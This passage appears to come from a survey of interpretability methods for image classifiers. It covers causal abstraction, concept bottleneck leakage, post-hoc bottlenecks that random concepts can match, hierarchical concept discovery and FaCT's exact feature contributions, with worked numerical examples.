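*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without that agreement showing where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter form of agreement, called constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own separate part of the network. An attribute tree would need something like this, because each node refers to a particular place in the embedding space.

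### Can any network match any algorithm?

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some internal state at each layer leads to each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then compute the algorithm's answer and select an internal state that makes the network give that answer, so the match reflects the map's computation rather than the network's.

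Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although they could not do the task. With a linear map, accuracy came close to 100% only once the model had finished training. On the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible map reached over 80% on networks with random weights.

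However, even flexible maps did not fit one algorithm for the task with pairs, which stored the first object and computed the answer from there. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough. A theorem that a suitable map exists does not guarantee that training will find it.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, as most of this research does. This rules out the most contrived matches, but it assumes that networks store concepts as directions, which is part of what the test was supposed to establish. The parasite features also show that a linear map can find a rule the network does not follow.

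Geiger and colleagues reply differently. They accept that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since each map can be used to control the network's output. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good explanation also predicts what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. There is no reason to expect a contrived map to extend to arrows.

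Evidence from Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this reply. When they trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, it had low accuracy on sentences with other names. Testing on unfamiliar kinds of input therefore catches some false matches. A tree must also be accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input if it is to describe a network rather than only fit it.

Another defence for concept trees is to find each node's direction from labelled pictures and fix it before looking at any class scores. This removes the freedom that the theorem depends on, which is to keep adjusting the map until the swaps succeed. The directions can still mix concepts, as the "ears" vector did, so the pictures need careful matching.

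### A proposed test for one attribute tree

The following test is a proposal, and no published study appears to have run it on an attribute tree. It uses the dog tree in which "tail" has the children "bushy" and "curled", and "nose" is a separate branch. The test requires photographs of dogs with bushy, curled tails and visible noses.

The first step is to find a direction for each node from matched pairs of pictures, such as the same dog with a bushy tail and with a smooth one. The direction for "bushy" is the average difference between the two embeddings in each pair. Researchers should fix all the directions before measuring any class scores.

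Next, edit the photographs and measure every node. Edits to the embedding would not work for this step, because all the nodes lie in the same layer. If the directions for "tail" and "bushy" have a dot product of 0.5, removing two units of "tail" from the embedding lowers "bushy" by one unit automatically. That follows from the angle between the directions, and says nothing about how the network computes either concept. An edit to the photograph goes through the whole network. If the tree is right, the results should be:

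| Edit to the photograph | "Tail" | "Bushy" | "Curled" | "Nose" | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf: make the tail smooth | Same | Falls | Same | Same | Falls |
| Sibling: straighten the tail | Same | Same | Falls | Same | Falls |
| Parent: remove the tail | Falls | Falls | Falls | Same | Falls furthest |
| Other branch: cover the nose | Same | Same | Same | Falls | Falls |

"Same" means no more change than after an edit of similar size to an unrelated part of the picture. Several results would count against the tree:

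- If "bushy" stays high after the tail is gone, it probably represents fur in general, and it does not belong under "tail".
- If smoothing the tail lowers "tail" as much as removing it does, the network does not separate the parent from the leaf.
- If straightening the tail also lowers "bushy", the siblings are not separate concepts for this network.
- If the dog score falls no further than it does after the unrelated edits, the tree does not explain the decision.

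The last step is to swap each concept in the embedding and check that the dog score changes as it did after the edit. Suppose the head computes

dog score = 2 × tail + 1 × bushy + 0 × curled + 3 × nose

and the photograph has one unit of each, for a score of 6. Without the bushiness the score is 5, without the curl it is still 6, and without the tail and both its children it is 3. "Curled" would then fail as part of an explanation of the decision, although it could stay in a tree that only describes what the network represents. If an edit lowers the score but the matching swap doesn't, the edit must have changed something else that the head uses.

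A leaf may matter even if changing it alone seems to have no effect. For example, an earlier layer might respond to a tail that is either bushy or curled, so changing one property makes no difference as long as the other remains. Changing both together would reveal this.

The test should also compare the tree with rearranged versions. A tree that puts "bushy" under "nose" has the same MSCD, but it predicts that covering the nose will lower "bushy". The results support the original arrangement only if it predicts them better than the alternatives do, including on breeds and backgrounds not used to find the directions.

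Finally, repeating the test with a different head on the same feature extractor would check the test itself. The four node columns should stay the same, and only the dog scores should change.

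## Does building the concepts into the network guarantee a faithful explanation?

One can change a network to fit an explanation instead of fitting an explanation to the network. This can guarantee that the network uses the features in its explanation, but not that those features match their names.

### Retraining a network on its own trees

LVX includes an optional last step in which Yang and Wang retrain the classifier. LVX first explains every training image, and the paths through the trees become extra labels. The network then trains for another 50 passes through the data on

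loss = classification loss + 0.1 × contrastive loss

A contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of images with shared labels together and pushes the others apart. This version uses the hierarchy, so two dogs that share the path from "tail" to "bushy" should end up closer than two that share only "tail". LVX updates the explanations every ten passes because the embeddings keep changing.

Accuracy improved on ordinary photographs, and by much more on unusual images:

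| Network | Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 77.33% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.76% | 70.28% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.13% | 76.54% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) | 18.96% | 23.32% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 24.10% | 31.42% |

The chest X-ray network also improved on 12 of its 14 diseases, and the retrained ResNet-18 was more accurate than three tree-based classifiers, including a neural-backed decision tree. But none of these comparisons shows how much the attributes contributed. A better control would be a network trained for 50 more passes without the trees, or with shuffled trees.

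On CIFAR-100, the retrained networks' explanations also agreed better with the human annotations. But a retrained network is a different network, so we can't infer anything about the original from the better match. The original embeddings may still fail to separate bushy tails from smooth ones even if the new embeddings do.

Retraining can also reinforce a wrong name. If LVX assigns short-tailed dogs on grass to "long tail", the contrastive loss will pull dogs on grass closer together, and the node will represent grass even more clearly. The head still computes the class directly from the embedding, without using the tree.

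### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model makes the concepts part of the decision. It turns the embedding into a list of concept scores and computes the class from those scores alone:

photograph → embedding *z* = *g*(*x*) → concept scores *c* = *π*(*z*) → class scores *h*(*c*)

The explanation is the list of concept scores, and a user can correct a score and see whether the prediction changes. Qu and Yatskar's tree classifier works similarly, with CLIP supplying the scores.

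The weakness of this design is leakage, which means that a concept score carries information other than the concept it is named after. Suppose a model has to tell huskies from German shepherds, and its only concept is "pointed ears". Both breeds have pointed ears, so the concept should be useless. But the score is a decimal number, and training can hide the background in it:

| Photograph | Pointed ears? | "Pointed ears" score | Husky score (100 × ears − 85) |
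|---|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | Yes | 0.9 | 5 |
| German shepherd on grass | Yes | 0.8 | −5 |

Both concept scores are above 0.5, so the model labels the ears correctly every time, and it also labels every breed correctly. Its explanation for the first photograph is "husky, because it has pointed ears". The model does compute the class from the ear score, but it distinguishes the breeds by the snow.

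*CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, measures leakage for each concept as

leakage = max(0, (*I*(score, class) − *I*(true concept, class))/*H*(class))

Here *H* is the uncertainty about the class, and *I* is how much knowing the score or the true concept reduces it. With equal numbers of each breed, *H* is 1 bit. The true concept removes none of this uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

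A simple remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before computing the class, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example, both scores become 1 and accuracy falls to 50%. That is the accuracy to expect from a model that uses only the ears concept, but the drop gives designers a reason to allow leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that performance can drop substantially when the class prediction uses only the bottleneck.

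Shuffling the concept labels among the training images is a more direct test. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model retrained on them can classify well only by leaking. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test and a related one to several designs. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a label-free bottleneck leaked strongly through its decimal scores. Label-free bottlenecks get their concept labels from CLIP instead of people.

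A low leakage score is not enough to establish faithfulness. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage of 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck and 0.1084 for the leakiest of four designs. The lowest value, 0.0017, came from a model that predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't explain the prediction.

### Random concepts can be nearly as accurate

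Standard bottlenecks need training images with concept labels, which are expensive. A post-hoc concept bottleneck starts from a trained network, keeps its feature extractor fixed and learns only the concept scores *π* and a new head *h*. The concept labels come from a separate dataset or from a vision-language model. Because the head is new, the model explains its own decisions, not the original classifier's.

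Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask whether the scores mean what their names say. They call *π* faithful if it minimises

average of loss(*π*(*g*(*x*)), true concepts of *x*), over images *x* from the task

This covers only part of what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by faithfulness. It addresses whether the "wet nose" score tracks wet noses, but not how the head uses the score.

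High class accuracy does not show that a bottleneck meets this standard, because meaningless concepts can produce it too. Take the husky classifier whose score is 0.1 × ears + 1 × snow − 1.5, and give it two arbitrary concepts:

"wet nose" = ears + snow

"long tail" = ears − snow

A new head can undo the mixing:

husky score = 0.55 × "wet nose" − 0.45 × "long tail" − 1.5

For a husky in snow at (1, 3), the concept scores are 4 and −2, and the husky score is 2.2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.6, the same as before. The husky score stays the same for every photograph, although neither concept has anything to do with noses or tails.

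Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the embeddings occupy only *m* dimensions of their space and the original head is linear, then *m* random concepts will almost certainly recover every prediction exactly. Embeddings often seem to occupy far fewer dimensions than they have numbers, so a modest list of random concepts can recover many of the predictions.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of bird species agree with the theory. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

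#### Checking the concepts with a fixed rule

To test the concepts themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of artificial images of objects with known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They trained bottlenecks on concept labels from different sources and classified each image with two heads. They trained the learned head on whatever scores the bottleneck produced. The oracle head applied the correct rule for assigning classes from true concepts, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

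| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, visually different images such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
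| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, an image encoder matched with text | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With Grounding DINO's labels, the oracle head barely beat random guessing, which would be right 2.8% of the time. The learned head was almost perfect in every row, so this problem did not show up in class accuracy.

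Concept accuracy can be misleading as well. Grounding DINO's row has one of the better concept accuracies but by far the worst oracle result. The detector often missed concepts that were present, but always answering "absent" is right 83% of the time for a concept that appears in one image out of six. In the second row, the scores were wrong 30% of the time, but the oracle head still worked. The learned directions were almost identical to the true ones, so the errors probably came from the cut-off between present and absent.

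#### Two sources of error

The first source of error is a difference between the images that teach the concepts and the images in the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate it by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from their embeddings:

difference ≈ 2 × (1 − 2 × error rate)

If the classifier is wrong half the time, the sets look alike and the difference is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the difference is 1.6. The correlation between this estimate and how much worse the concept scores became on the new images was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on the bird photographs.

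The estimate needs no concept labels for the task, so one could apply it to LVX's support images. It would show whether the images look unlike the classifier's training data, but not whether "long tail" stands for grass, since the lawns may appear in both the support images and the training data.

The other source is systematic mistakes in the labels. Random mistakes largely cancel out, which is why labels with 25% random errors still gave good concepts. But if a vision-language model labels every stretch of water "boat", the concept score will learn to respond to water. The mistakes do no harm if

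average of (given label − true label) × *zⱼ* = 0

for every number *zⱼ* in the embedding, which means that nothing the network represents can predict them.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking sources of labels by how strongly their mistakes correlate with the embeddings. This ranking favors Grounding DINO, with an average correlation of 0.142, over CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). The oracle head gives the opposite ranking, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. The correlation can show that mistakes are systematic, but it seems a poor way to choose between sources.

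Correct concept scores don't rule out leakage either. In the first row of the table, every concept score was correct, but one measure of leakage was 0.56 for the learned head, compared with 0 by definition for the oracle head. A bottleneck therefore has to pass separate tests for what its scores mean and for what information its head uses from them.

### Splitting concepts into smaller ones

Concept embedding models give the head more to work with by representing each concept as a vector instead of a single number. The model computes one vector for the concept's presence and one for its absence, then mixes them according to the probability *p* that the concept is present:

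concept vector = *p* × (vector for present) + (1 − *p*) × (vector for absent)

Representing each concept as a vector instead of a single number usually makes the model more accurate, but it also leaves more room for leakage. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared probes that predicted the bird species from a model's concept vectors with probes that used only its concept scores. The probes that used vectors were 5.30 percentage points more accurate in one setting and 16.34 points more accurate in a harder one.

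*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses this extra information to find new concepts. Its method, Concept Splitting, starts with a model trained on broad concepts such as "contains vegetables". It trains a sparse autoencoder on the concept vectors of all the images in which the model detects vegetables. Each feature the autoencoder learns becomes a possible sub-concept, such as "contains onions". The method uses a second autoencoder to find sub-concepts among the images without vegetables.

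The sub-concepts then become labels for a new network, a hierarchical concept embedding model, in which the parent's probability depends on its children:

*p*(parent) = ½ × (highest *p* among sub-concepts of "present" + 1 − highest *p* among sub-concepts of "absent")

If "onions" has a probability of 0.9 and the most likely sub-concept of "no vegetables" has 0.2, the probability of vegetables is ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. The links between parents and children are therefore part of the computation, unlike the links in an LVX tree.

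Hill and colleagues checked the sub-concepts against known concepts that they had left out of training. On five datasets, the average AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. These averages exclude any discovered sub-concept that didn't match a known one with an AUC above 0.7, so they show that some sub-concepts are meaningful but not that most are.

On ImageNet, Hill and colleagues named the sub-concepts with CLIP and asked 20 people about the results:

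| Question | "Yes", discovered sub-concepts | "Yes", random control |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sub-concept an example of its parent? | 60.6% | 3.8% |
| Does this image show the sub-concept? | 54.8% | 0.9% |

The method clearly beats random words and random images, but those are weak baselines. In 38.7% of answers to the second question, people said the image did not show what the name described. A stricter control would use the names of other sub-concepts with the same parent.

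A concept's name can leave out much of the information a model stores under it. On a task built from handwritten digits, a standard bottleneck was 23% accurate and a concept embedding model was 92% accurate, even though both had the same concepts and predicted them almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). Most of the improvement must therefore come from information in the embedding model's vectors that the concept scores do not show. Some of it may be useful detail, such as which digit appears, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell.

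#### When a correction makes the answer worse

If a concept's score measures what its name describes, correcting a wrong score should usually improve the model's accuracy. Correcting the broad concepts and many of the discovered ones did help, though a few corrections had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Correcting a score doesn't remove leakage, because the model still computes the vector for "onions" from the photograph, and that vector can still carry other information.

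The problem was more noticeable in deeper trees. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), a follow-up by Hill and colleagues, the autoencoder has two levels, and a lower-level feature can be active only when its parent is. This produces chains such as "fruit", "apple" and "red apple". Hill and colleagues tested it on computer-generated pictures of kitchens, where the model has to identify a recipe from its ingredients. The discovered concepts matched known ones about equally well on both levels (0.80 and 0.79), and the model was 58% accurate, compared with 57% for the version with one level of sub-concepts.

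Yet correcting some of the discovered concepts made the model less accurate, particularly on the kitchen pictures. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause. Suppose the feature labeled "red apple" also responds to red peppers. In a picture of a salad with green apples and a red pepper, the feature is active and helps the model answer "salad". An expert who sees no red apples sets the feature to zero, which fits the label but removes evidence the model was using. A drop in accuracy after a correction can therefore indicate that a label is wrong, even if the feature matches a known concept fairly well.

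### Tracing a feature's exact contribution

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that lets one calculate exactly how much each feature adds to a class score. The network's features are not tied to any list of names, so they don't have to fit a human vocabulary.

In an ordinary network, each layer adds constants and applies non-linear steps, so there is no obvious way to divide the final score among the features. FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have no constants. For an input *x* and a weight vector *w* of length 1, such a layer computes

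output = (*w* · *x*) × |cos(*w*, *x*)|^(*B* − 1)

where *B* is a fixed setting. For any particular input, the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A stack of these layers also gives a weighted sum, although the weights differ from one image to the next.

FaCT places a sparse autoencoder between two of these layers and passes only the rebuilt embedding on to the rest of the network. Every class score is then

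class score = sum over features of (activation × weight for this image)

For one photograph of a school bus, an early feature for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score. The contributions add up to the whole score. One can trace each feature back to the pixels in the same way.

An autoencoder attached to a finished network usually misses part of the embedding, and the network may rely on the missing part. FaCT avoids this because its later layers receive only what the autoencoder captures. However, FaCT is a new classifier, so its explanations are exact only for FaCT itself. Its accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 percentage points below that of the original B-cos networks.

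A feature's exact contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a B-cos layer with *B* = 2 and *w* = (0.6, 0.8) receives two features with activations of 3 and 4. The cosine is 1, so the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, of which the first feature contributes 1.8. Without that feature, *w* · *x* is 3.2 and the cosine falls to 0.8, so the output is 2.56. The output drops by 2.44 rather than 1.8 because removing the first feature also lowers the second feature's effective weight.

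Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested the contributions by deletion. Removing features in order of their contribution lowered the class score and accuracy faster than removing them in the order given by earlier measures of importance. At one of the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of features contributes to every decision. The network depends on these features, but they do little to explain why it predicted one class over another. Contribution still gave the best deletion order when the researchers left these features in place.

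#### A correct sum with the wrong names

None of this depends on how people name the features. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues mostly show them with example images in which the relevant pixels are highlighted. In a study with 38 people, participants found the features much easier to interpret than the channels of an ordinary B-cos network. This suggests that the features look coherent, but two people can still describe the same images differently.

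Parchami-Araghi and colleagues named features with CLIP-Dissect, one of the labelling methods that Kopf and colleagues tested. In their example, the network labels a photograph of basketball as volleyball. Four features contribute to the scores of both sports, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe them as a ball, jerseys, a person with a shirt, and limbs. CLIP-Dissect's names for them are "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible", even though the researchers picked the best of three suggestions for each.

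The third feature's contribution to the volleyball score is the same whether its name is "rugby" or "person with a shirt". But "rugby" suggests that the network confused three sports, while "person with a shirt" suggests that it responded to clothing. Only the second name would lead someone to expect the same mistake with a photograph of a person in a shirt who isn't playing a sport.
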